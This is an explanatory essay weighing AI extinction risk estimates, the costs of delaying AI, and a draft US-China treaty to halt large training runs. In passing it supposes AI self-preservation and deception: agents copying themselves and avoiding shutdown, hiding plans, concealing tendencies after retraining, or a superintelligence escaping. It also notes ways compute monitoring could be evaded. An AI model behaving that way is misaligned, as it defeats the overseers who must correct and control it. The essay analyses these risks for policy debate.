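If AI systems are already making AI research faster, the remaining time may be shorter than past progress suggests. METR reported in June that agents could recreate complex programs without seeing the original code, a task that would take people weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in November 2026 that AI was already speeding up research at one leading company. Everyone who wrote the project's update expected that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development.

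That same month, Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings.

Researchers already expected this kind of weakness when Field and colleagues interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Fifteen distinguished between carrying out an experiment and deciding which one is worth doing, and they often thought deciding would be harder to automate. That would limit how much AI could speed up research. If a project takes eight weeks of coding and testing and two weeks of choosing what to try, AI that codes and tests ten times as fast would cut the total from ten weeks to 2.8, making research about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did the coding and testing instantly, research could go no more than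 five times as fast until AI also got better at choosing.

Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They usually reasoned that it would make every other danger arrive sooner, and 17 feared that people and institutions would fall behind. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. The sample does not represent the whole field. It probably includes too many people who take the idea seriously, because only 25 of the 182 invited agreed to take part, and many of them had published on the subject or came through the interviewers' contacts.

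Some interviewees also said they would change their minds if AI could, for example, write 10,000 correct lines of code or work alone on a 40-hour project. METR's results suggest that models have since passed the second test on at least some kinds of software work. Further evidence may be harder to get if companies keep research-capable models for themselves, as half of the 20 researchers who gave a clear view expected. The people with the best information about self-improvement would then also have the largest financial stake in it.

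### What researchers and forecasters expected

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the largest survey of AI researchers on extinction, which AI Impacts ran in October 2023. AI Impacts contacted people who had recently published in one of six leading AI journals and conferences, and 2,778 of them, about 15%, replied. The median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. Between 38% and 51% of respondents put it at 10% or more.

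That survey refutes the claim that only a few eccentrics worry about extinction, but its percentages deserve little trust. When AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When it asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, the forecast gave the same chance by 2116, although the two questions mean nearly the same thing. Respondents also expected AI to take about 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. In November 2026, three years after the survey, the newsletter Understanding AI reported that a mathematician had used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems.

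From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament comparing AI experts with superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events, mostly in politics and economics. The 169 participants, who also included specialists in other dangers, made forecasts alone and then debated them in teams, with prizes for accuracy and persuasive explanations. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The two groups moved only slightly closer over months of debate.

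*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a smaller, more intensive experiment that the institute then ran. For eight weeks in 2023, 11 people who worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, read and discussed each other's arguments. The worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

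The worried group and the sceptics could each explain the other's case, so they had not simply misunderstood each other. They also largely agreed about eventual capability, as both thought AI would very probably surpass people at nearly all mental tasks by 2100. Both saw a large chance of a very bad outcome involving AI over the next thousand years, 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics. The sceptics expected change to be slow, with people adapting along the way, and wanted much stronger evidence before accepting a dramatic prediction. The worried group thought creating something more intelligent than people was dangerous enough to put the burden of proof on anyone who called it safe.

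In 2025 the institute checked some of the nearer predictions from its tournament and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad that year. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and AI experts 8.6%. But participants who made better short-term forecasts were not clearly more or less worried about extinction.

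The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of more recent forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Superforecasters and the public were the least accurate, AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd was too cautious as well. He predicted that AI would solve 32% of a difficult set of mathematics problems by the end of the year, and it had solved 94% by September.

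These results are a good reason to trust superforecasters less about the speed of AI, but a weaker reason to doubt their estimates of extinction. Suppose a superforecaster gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would arrive before 2035, when it would carry a 2% risk of extinction, and a 90% chance that it would arrive later, when the risk would be 0.2%. These invented numbers give a total risk of 0.38%, which matches the tournament's median. If the forecaster corrected the mistake about speed by raising the chance of early arrival to 80%, the total would rise to about 1.6%, roughly four times the original estimate but still only about half the AI experts' figure.

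The experts' better record on speed does not make them right about extinction either. People who believe AI is dangerous are more likely to study it, and predicting how quickly a model will learn mathematics is different from predicting whether it will obey. Company leaders did best in Todd's comparison, and some, including Amodei, give estimates of catastrophe well above the median in any of these surveys. They see unreleased models before anyone else, but they also profit if people think those models are powerful. The forecasting record supports planning for fast progress. It gives little reason to prefer a risk estimate of 3% to one of 20%, though it does make 0.1% look overconfident, because that figure leaves almost no room for being wrong about how well people will adapt.

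### What would change minds

Rosenberg and colleagues asked their participants which events before 2030 would most change their estimates. One of the most informative was a finding by an independent group such as METR that AI could copy itself, obtain resources and avoid being shut down. Even so, the participants expected that learning whether any one such event had happened would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. Most of the disagreement was about what would happen after 2030.

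Sceptics would have good reason to worry more if an agent kept an unwanted aim after its task had ended, or resumed it in a different task. So far the agents have mostly been trying to pass the tests they were given. It would also be alarming if agents regularly hid their plans from people, or if a company retrained a model to remove a dangerous tendency and later found that the model had only learned to conceal it. Much larger accidents would also be a reason to worry, especially if a company knew its agents were causing harm and could not stop them.

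People who fear AI should worry less if increasingly capable models repeatedly had a real chance to gain control, with no sign that anyone was watching, and did not take it. They should worry even less if researchers could identify a model's aims from its weights and use them to predict its behavior in a new situation. A review that found the risk low because of safeguards and training, even though the model was plainly capable of causing a catastrophe, would be far more reassuring than METR's. So would evidence that AI research had stopped speeding up even though machines were doing most of it.

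Both camps also need to know how often agents misbehave per unit of work. If a company recorded 10 serious incidents in a million hours of agent work one year and 15 in ten million hours the next, the total would rise by half, but the rate would fall by 85%. Readers cannot tell from OpenAI's list of 19 cases whether the rate is rising or falling unless the company also publishes how much work its agents did and how closely it monitored them.

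## What delay would cost and how much risk would justify it

Marc Andreessen argues in his manifesto that any deceleration of AI "will cost lives", and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder" (Fortune, 2023). He also thinks medicine is "in the stone age" compared with what people and machines could achieve together, according to Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023).

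"Murder" is the wrong word for deaths caused by delay, because murder requires intent. A government that delays a product for fear of an accident is trying to prevent deaths, even if it miscalculates. But Andreessen's underlying point holds, because the death of a patient waiting for a cure matters as much as any other. The same reasoning applies to the people who build AI. Fortune asked about the lives that AI might end, and a company that adds one percentage point to the chance of extinction causes 80 million deaths on average. Anyone who takes Andreessen's principle seriously has to compare the expected deaths from delay with the expected deaths from AI.

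### Deaths on each side

About 60 million people die each year, out of some 8 billion. On the most generous assumption, AI would end all death as soon as it arrived, so a year's delay would cost 60 million lives. Extinction would cost 8 billion. The delay breaks even for people now alive if it cuts the risk of extinction by:

60 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.0075, or 0.75 percentage points

If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the break-even point falls to 0.075 points.

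A year's delay could lead to as many deaths if AI's benefits arrived gradually as if they arrived all at once. If AI prevented 5% of deaths in its first year, 10% in its second and all of them from the twentieth, a year's delay would mean 3 million more deaths in each of 20 years, or 60 million in total. The toll would be lower only if something other than AI progress limited how quickly the benefits arrived. If hospitals and clinical trials already had more discoveries than they could handle, a year without better models might lead to very few extra deaths.

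Counting years of life can also lower the break-even point, because people who die in a given year are usually older than average. If each of them lost 15 years and extinction took 40 years from everyone, the break-even point would be about 0.28 points. But if AI ended ageing, everyone would lose centuries in either case, and the break-even point would return to 0.75 points.

The amount of risk a year's delay removes depends on how much there is to begin with. For that starting risk, the table uses three of the estimates from the forecasting studies described earlier. The reduction is based on a guess that a year of safety work removes a tenth of the risk.

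| Estimated risk | Risk removed by a year's delay | If AI would end all death | If AI would prevent a tenth of deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% (median superforecaster) | 0.038 points | Build | Build |
| 3% (median AI expert) | 0.3 points | Build | Wait |
| 20% (median of the worried group) | 2 points | Wait | Wait |

### What AI has saved so far

AI's measured benefits still fall far short of preventing a tenth of deaths. The best medical evidence comes from a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, whose full results Gommers and colleagues published in The Lancet in January 2026. Radiologists using AI found 80.5% of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and did so without raising more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though this could have been chance. The trial did not measure deaths. Breast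 cancer kills roughly 670,000 people a year worldwide, so even if AI screening prevented a tenth of those deaths, it would reduce all deaths by only about 0.1%.

AI has also begun to produce drugs. Insilico Medicine used it to discover and design rentosertib, a treatment for scarred lungs. In a trial published in 2025, patients on the highest dose gained about 98 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost about 20. The trial included only 71 people, and larger trials take years no matter how quickly a drug is designed.

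Productivity gains also shrink before they reach customers. A 2026 study by He and colleagues followed 802 programmers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of changes they submitted did double, and the share that the company reversed did not rise. But Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% and software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

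These results suggest that a pause today would lead to far fewer than 60 million deaths a year. Most proposals would leave existing AI in use, so a pause would forgo only the benefits the next models would have added. Accelerationists can fairly reply that present gains are a poor guide to those benefits. AI that can prove famous theorems may soon do much of the work of medical research, and a pause at that point would lead to more deaths.

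### Counting people not yet born

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with an argument that seems to favour speed even more strongly than Andreessen's. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains roughly 10^13 stars. If an advanced civilisation could support 10 billion people around each, every second of delay in settling those stars would lose more than 10 trillion possible lives. A utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible, might conclude that faster technological progress matters most.

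Bostrom concluded that safety matters much more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a short delay wastes a tiny fraction of the future, while extinction loses all of it. If the future could last a billion years, a one-year delay would lose a billionth of it. One more percentage point of extinction risk would lose a hundredth of it on average, as much as a delay of 10 million years.

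This argument requires possible future people to count about as much as living ones. It also treats extinction as the end of everything valuable, and people who would welcome AI successors disagree. Even someone who accepts both assumptions should not wait forever, because nuclear war or a plague could destroy humanity in the meantime. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), the time to launch is when another year of safety work would remove no more risk than the year itself adds. If other dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, waiting is worthwhile as long as each year lowers the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational to accept a risk of a few percent.

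### Jones's model of growth and survival

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a paper that an economics journal published the following year, asks how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for economic growth. In his simplest model, consumption per person grows at a rate g while AI is running, and each year carries a chance δ of extinction. After T years consumption has multiplied by e^(gT), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). Society does best by running AI until:

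v(c) = g/δ

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, expressed as a multiple of a year's consumption. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, and a year of life is typically valued at $250,000, so v is now about 6. As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose and less need of further wealth, and eventually another year of growth is not worth the danger.

Jones supposes that AI would raise growth to 10% a year. If the risk is 1% a year, the ratio of growth to risk (g/δ) is 10, which is above the threshold of 6, so society should switch the AI on. If the risk is 2%, the ratio is 5, and society should never switch it on. He made up both risks for illustration.

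How long society should run the AI depends on *risk aversion*, which Jones writes as γ, a measure of how quickly extra consumption becomes less satisfying. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction. With a 1% annual risk of extinction, society should then run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction over that time. If γ is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, becoming 57% richer and accepting a 4% chance of extinction.

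The difference arises because satisfaction has a ceiling when γ is 2. On Jones's scale, an average American is at 6, and even infinite wealth would raise that person only to 7. Someone who stakes everything to get from 6 to 7 should refuse if the chance of losing is above one in seven, or 14%. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would take people part of the way anyway, which lowers the limit to about 7%.

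That last figure comes from his second model, in which society decides once whether to adopt AI and faces all the risk immediately. The 2023 version gives these limits on acceptable risk:

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite wealth at once | Infinite wealth, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
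| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Halving the death rate would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200. When γ is 2 or 3, that matters far more than any amount of wealth because, in this model, extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. Accelerationists therefore have a much stronger argument from medicine than from prosperity.

When future generations are given more weight, the acceptable risk falls towards zero if AI brings only wealth, as *Astronomical Waste* would suggest, but rises above 90% in one of Jones's examples if AI also lengthens lives. The two papers differ because Jones compares adopting AI now with never adopting it, so a refusal denies longer lives to every later generation. Bostrom compares getting advanced technology sooner with getting it later, when later generations would still receive nearly all the benefit. Most proposals for restriction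 are for a delay, so Bostrom's comparison fits them better. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait until AI is safer and that his model leaves out that option. He also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, so anyone who considers the extinction risk worse would accept less of it.

Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs*, added ordinary growth without AI to the model, which in one case shortened the best running time from 37 years to 15. Houlden also tested a six-month pause that cut the annual risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. In the best case, the pause raised the value of the future by 3.27%. Under many assumptions, however, the delay to growth outweighed the added safety, and the pause lowered that value by around 0.4%.

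Society could also reduce the risk by spending money instead of delaying AI. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, notes that the United States gave up about 4% of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a risk of death of roughly 0.3%. American officials value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country produces per head in a year. Jones found that spending at least 1% of national output every year to reduce the risk from AI was justified in most of the cases he tried, even when he gave no weight to future generations. For the United States, 1% is about $300 billion a year. An accelerationist who accepts that there is even a small risk has little reason to object, since effective safety research need not delay any cure.

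### Bostrom's case for existing people

Bostrom noted in 2003 that his conclusion would change if only existing people counted, because they might die of old age before the benefits arrived. He works through that case in detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, whereas critics often compare it to Russian roulette. Doing nothing isn't safe either, because about 170,000 people die every day.

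His simplest calculation assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. With a chance x that it kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

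The 97% figure is easy to misuse. It compares launching now with never launching, as Jones's limits do. An average also can't distinguish a 97% chance that everyone dies from a certainty that 97% of people will. Bostrom treats the calculation as a starting point and then allows people to wait while safety research reduces the risk. These are some of the best waiting times in his basic version:

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | 5% risk at the start | 20% | 50% | 80% |
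|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The longest waits come when the risk starts high and safety research moves at a moderate pace. If research is very slow, waiting is pointless, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough. In this version, valuing later years of life less than earlier ones lengthens many of the waits, while expecting life after superintelligence to be much better shortens them.

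Bostrom also considers the possibility that researchers will learn fastest once they have the finished system to study. In that case he advises "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means building the system quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before using it widely. This resembles Amodei's case for pacing, though MIRI's researchers would object that a finished superintelligence might escape while people were studying it.

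The waiting times in Bostrom's table are probably too short. He derives a constant death rate of one in 40, or 2.5% a year, from the 40 years of remaining life. But 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75% of the world's population a year. That rate will rise as people now alive grow older, but over the next few years his figure is about three times too high. For someone who starts with a 20% risk and expects research to remove a tenth of it each year, using 0.75% in his formula lengthens the best wait from eight months to about 11 years, or somewhat less after allowing for ageing.

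People's interests also conflict in ways an average doesn't show. Someone who cares only about their own survival, and expects AI to end death, should accept a year's delay only if it cuts the risk by more than their own chance of dying that year. That chance is about 5% for an 80-year-old American and about 0.01% for a ten-year-old. Bostrom therefore expects people who are old, sick or poor to have more to gain from an early launch. He adds that grandparents may care more about their grandchildren's prospects than their own, though grandchildren may put their grandparents first too.

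Häggström, who credits Bostrom with shaping his views, was appalled. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that the paper leaves out future generations and most of what living people want. He doubts the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. He also thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, a condition the paper never mentions. A similar objection applies to delay, since people who are dying now have not consented to it.

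Another critic, commenting online on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argued that any earlier generation that followed this reasoning would have gambled humanity's future on a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that he does not endorse counting only existing people as a complete moral view, but he pointed out that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who may live thousands of years from now. Evidence about the public's views is mixed. Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber found in 2019 that most people they surveyed did not consider extinction uniquely bad when asked plainly, but many more did when prompted to think about its long-term consequences.

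### Whether waiting helps, and whether it ends

None of these calculations can justify a delay that leaves AI as dangerous as before. In Bostrom's basic model, if safety research makes no progress, the best choice is to launch at once even with a 95% risk, because everyone will die anyway. A badly designed pause could increase the danger. Bostrom warns that work might move to less careful developers, or that chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, causing a sudden jump in AI afterwards. Whether governments could prevent this depends on how well they could enforce a halt.

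A pause might also never end. Bostrom suggests that if the people in charge were always fairly young and healthy, each group would have its own reasons to wait. For anyone who gives moral weight to future generations, a permanent ban would itself be an existential catastrophe. If a pause cut the risk of extinction from 20% to 10% but had an 11% chance of becoming permanent, the chance of getting safe superintelligence would be 0.89 × 0.90, or about 80%, the same as without the pause. Someone fairly content with human life as it is could accept a much higher chance of a permanent ban.

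| | Favours building sooner | Favours delay |
|---|---|---|
| People who count | Only those alive now | Future generations too, if AI would still arrive later |
| Main benefit of AI | Much longer lives | Mostly wealth, with γ of 2 or more |
| Deaths the next models would prevent | Most of them, soon | Few, or ones that existing AI could prevent |
| Risk removed by a year's delay, if AI would end all death | Under 0.75 points | Over 0.75 points |
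| Chance that the pause in the example never ends | Over 11% | Under 11% |

People can't choose these values independently. Jones points out that the futures in which AI would raise living standards most also seem the most likely to carry an existential risk. Accelerationists who expect AI to cure ageing within a few years are predicting a system far more capable than any scientist, so they can't also argue that the risk is near zero because AI will remain a modest tool. Likewise, advocates of restriction who fear a machine that could outthink all of humanity have to accept that a safe version might save an enormous number of lives, and that each year spent making it safe could mean tens of millions of deaths it would have prevented.

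## Whether a halt could be agreed and enforced

A pause makes nobody safer if the work moves to a country that ignores it. The most detailed plan for preventing this is a draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. They accept that no government is ready to sign it and expect a halt might have to last decades.

### The draft agreement

The United States and China would sign first and form a council in which either could veto any decision. They would then press other countries to join. Taiwan, where the company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, could accept the terms without signing, as it does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

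The main limits apply to the amount of arithmetic in a training run, which engineers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each operation is one simple calculation, such as multiplying two numbers.

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run, after checking its code and data |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
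| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Forbidden |

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train its V3 model, released in December 2024. The ban would therefore stop companies from training even a model of that size, though people could keep using existing models.

Each country would have 120 days to register every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s and move it to a site open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Owners would keep their chips and could use them for permitted work. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

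Governments would forbid work on better AI chips and research that makes general AI systems much more capable or much cheaper to train. Researchers could still develop AI for particular uses, such as finding drugs. To enforce the ban, officials would interview scientists, track where former AI researchers work and place auditors in some organisations. Governments would also offer asylum to whistleblowers.

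A country that suspected another of hiding a data centre could request an inspection, and the suspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the council would have to approve each inspection unanimously, so the United States or China could block an inspection of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled this procedure, has a safer rule: an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its council vote to stop it. Under the AI agreement, the two powers would have to rely on their own spies when the council deadlocked.

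Countries that refused to join could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If one of them tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would first impose measures such as sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. A member could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters, and it would still face attack if it resumed the work.

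Scher and colleagues cite attacks on Iraq and Iran as military precedents, but neither country had nuclear weapons. Nobody could bomb American or Chinese data centres without risking nuclear war. Force might therefore stop a smaller country, but the two main members would keep to the agreement only as long as both wanted it.

### Why inspectors could count chips

Very few companies can make the specialised chips that frontier training needs. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print them, and two or three companies make most of the memory they need. A country would find it hard to copy this supply chain in secret.

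Large data centres are also easy to spot. The chips in a cluster of 100,000 H100s draw about 70 megawatts, so the site needs large power lines and gives off heat that satellites can detect. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find clusters of about 10,000 chips. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be quite hard to find.

The number of chips determines how long a forbidden training run would take. The middle column below uses Scher and colleagues' figures, and the last column extends them to a run 100 times larger, closer in size to recent frontier training runs.

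| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years |
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years |

A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could break the limit in less than two weeks, but it would need about three years to finish a frontier-sized run. Inspectors could therefore miss some small clusters without losing control of the most dangerous training. An open violation would be harder to stop. The chips would still exist, so a government that expelled the inspectors from one very large data centre could finish a frontier-sized run in 12 days. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger and mention that the two powers could install switches to disable each other's chips, but they left the switches out of the draft.

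### What would make counting less useful

Better algorithms are the most serious problem for enforcing a halt. The computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and someone with 16 unregistered chips could train it in a week. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold.

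Distributed training would make clusters harder to find. Chips exchange far more data when they train a model than when they run a finished one, so inspectors could fit slow cables that allow people to use a model but not train one. If researchers learned to train well over slow connections, that check would fail and a developer could spread the work over many small sites. The draft would forbid research on such methods, but researchers have already published some.

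Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100 chips into China. Inspectors can compare factories' sales records with registered chips, but many chips would be unaccounted for at the start, and governments will have more to find the longer they wait.

Developers also now rely less on one enormous training run. They improve a trained model by having it attempt many problems and rewarding its successes, or by giving it more time to think before it answers. While a model attempts problems, its chips do much the same work as chips serving customers, so an inspector would find it harder to distinguish this training from ordinary use.

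One of the draft's assumptions is out of date. The draft assumed that the models of August 2025 could do little to advance AI research, so inspectors could mostly ignore how people used existing models. It warned that this would change if AI became able to automate AI development. AI now does a growing share of the research at leading companies, so inspectors might have to check what permitted models are working on as well as whether anyone is training new ones. They could do this in a registered data centre, but not on every small cluster running a downloaded open-weight model.

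### The surveillance objection

Dan Hendrycks called for a pause at the DealBook Summit in November 2026. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain implant company Neuralink, objected that enforcing a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state", Constantin reports.

This exaggerates what inspectors would need at first. They would watch data centres and chip factories, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency watches nuclear sites with more than 1,400 cameras. American regulators already keep two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, and few people feel spied on. Hendrycks wanted to stop only the largest training runs, and that would take less monitoring than the full draft.

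The objection is stronger against the limits on research, because inspectors would have to watch people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and a government could interview that many. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions know the basics. Some of them could make a forbidden discovery with a notebook and an ordinary computer. Officials would also have to decide which ideas are too dangerous to publish, and a government could use that power against its critics.

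Scher and colleagues cite American controls on encryption as a legal precedent. Until 1996 the United States treated strong encryption software as a weapon and restricted its export. The precedent also shows that such controls can fail. People had copied the program PGP around the world within a few years of its release in 1991.

The draft's defenders reply that the alternative could be worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. A halt would give governments time to prevent this. This is a good reply to people who expect superintelligence soon, but a weak one to those who think it is far away, because they would be giving up real freedom to prevent a dictatorship they don't expect.

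Hodak's warning would also become more accurate the longer a ban lasted. If algorithms kept improving despite the ban, the smallest amount of hardware that needed monitoring would shrink until it included home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and say it would be wrong to try. So a ban would probably be compatible with a free society for a few years, but perhaps not for decades.

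### When a rival keeps going

Another objection is that the careful side would stop while its rival carried on. The draft avoids this in principle because both powers would stop together and check on each other. Their willingness to do so would depend on how much danger they see.

The table uses invented numbers to show how one side's average result changes when racing carries a 20% chance of disaster. A mutual halt is worth 3 points to each side. If only one side races and there is no disaster, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both race without a disaster, each gets 2. A disaster leaves both at −15, whoever caused it.

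| | No danger, rival halts | No danger, rival races | 20% danger, rival halts | 20% danger, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | 3 | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| Race | 5 | 2 | 1 | −1.4 |

If neither side sees any danger, they are in a *prisoner's dilemma*. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both end up with 2 points, when they could have had 3 by stopping. Inspections would not solve this, because each side would rather race even if it were certain that the other had stopped. A halt would need a penalty for racing worth more than 2 points, such as sanctions or losing access to chips.

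If both sides believe in the 20% danger, each does best by copying the other, as in Katja Grace's game. Game theorists call this an *assurance game*, because each side is willing to halt but needs evidence that the other will keep its promise, which inspections can provide. John Strand, who runs a security company, said in TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* that slowing down works only if each side believes the other will too.

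With these payoffs, the change comes at a 10% chance of disaster. The more likely a side thinks disaster is, the less confident it needs to be that its rival will halt. At 12%, it should halt only if it is at least 81% confident that its rival will, but at 20% it needs to be only 44% confident. If a second racer raised the chance of disaster from 20% to 30%, a side should halt even if it knew that its rival would not.

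A halt is hardest to secure when only one side fears AI. The other side will race, and the fearful side then usually does better by racing too. Inspections cannot help in this case, so an agreement would require either penalties for racing or evidence that persuades the unworried side of the danger.

### Where Washington and Beijing stand

Donald Trump rejected a slowdown in September 2026, saying that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar. Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) reports that he has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity. If he means both statements, he sees the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, and better inspections would not change his mind.

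China's government also criticised the companies, calling their proposals "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". A government spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said confrontation would disrupt the global governance of AI. Chinese officials had some reason to be suspicious. Dario Amodei had written that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world, and he still wants the United States to restrict chip exports while it negotiates with China over safety. A slower race on those terms would help keep China behind. Scher and colleagues propose better terms for China, under which members could normally buy chips from one another and the United States would give up its lead.

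China has proposed international governance of AI but not a limit on training. It published a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. Chinese officials emphasise human control, a central role for the United Nations and access to AI for poorer countries. Within China, companies must pass a security assessment before offering many chatbots to the public, so regulators are used to requiring permission, though political content is one of their main concerns.

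Despite this public disagreement, the two governments agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks about risks and benefits. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) says their Washington summit produced no major breakthroughs. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" instead, so the name does not mean that the talks were about superintelligence. The Chinese announcement called them an AI dialogue.

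The hotline could still prevent a disaster. If runaway American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, American officials could use it to explain that the attack was an accident. Scher and colleagues list such hotlines among the early steps towards their treaty, but hotlines do not limit what anyone may build.

Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower agreement in 2024 about decisions to use nuclear weapons. But EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the same summit Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI,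 while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. The United States had also tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

In a 2026 Caixin opinion article, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (roughly, "What should the US–China AI dialogue discuss next?"), Gilad Abiri suggests that the United States and China discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That seems a more realistic next step than a halt, since each government could apply such rules to its own companies without letting foreign inspectors into its data centres. But the rules would do less than a halt to address a system that became dangerous during training.

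The American lead is too short for the United States to halt alone for long. Sebastian Raschka, a machine learning researcher, calculated in December 2026 that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed model available to the public. Epoch AI put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months. The true lead is probably longer, because American companies have stronger models that they have not released. Followers can also copy what leaders have shown to work, so Chinese companies might slow down if the Americans stopped, but probably not enough for a lead of several months to last through a halt of several years.

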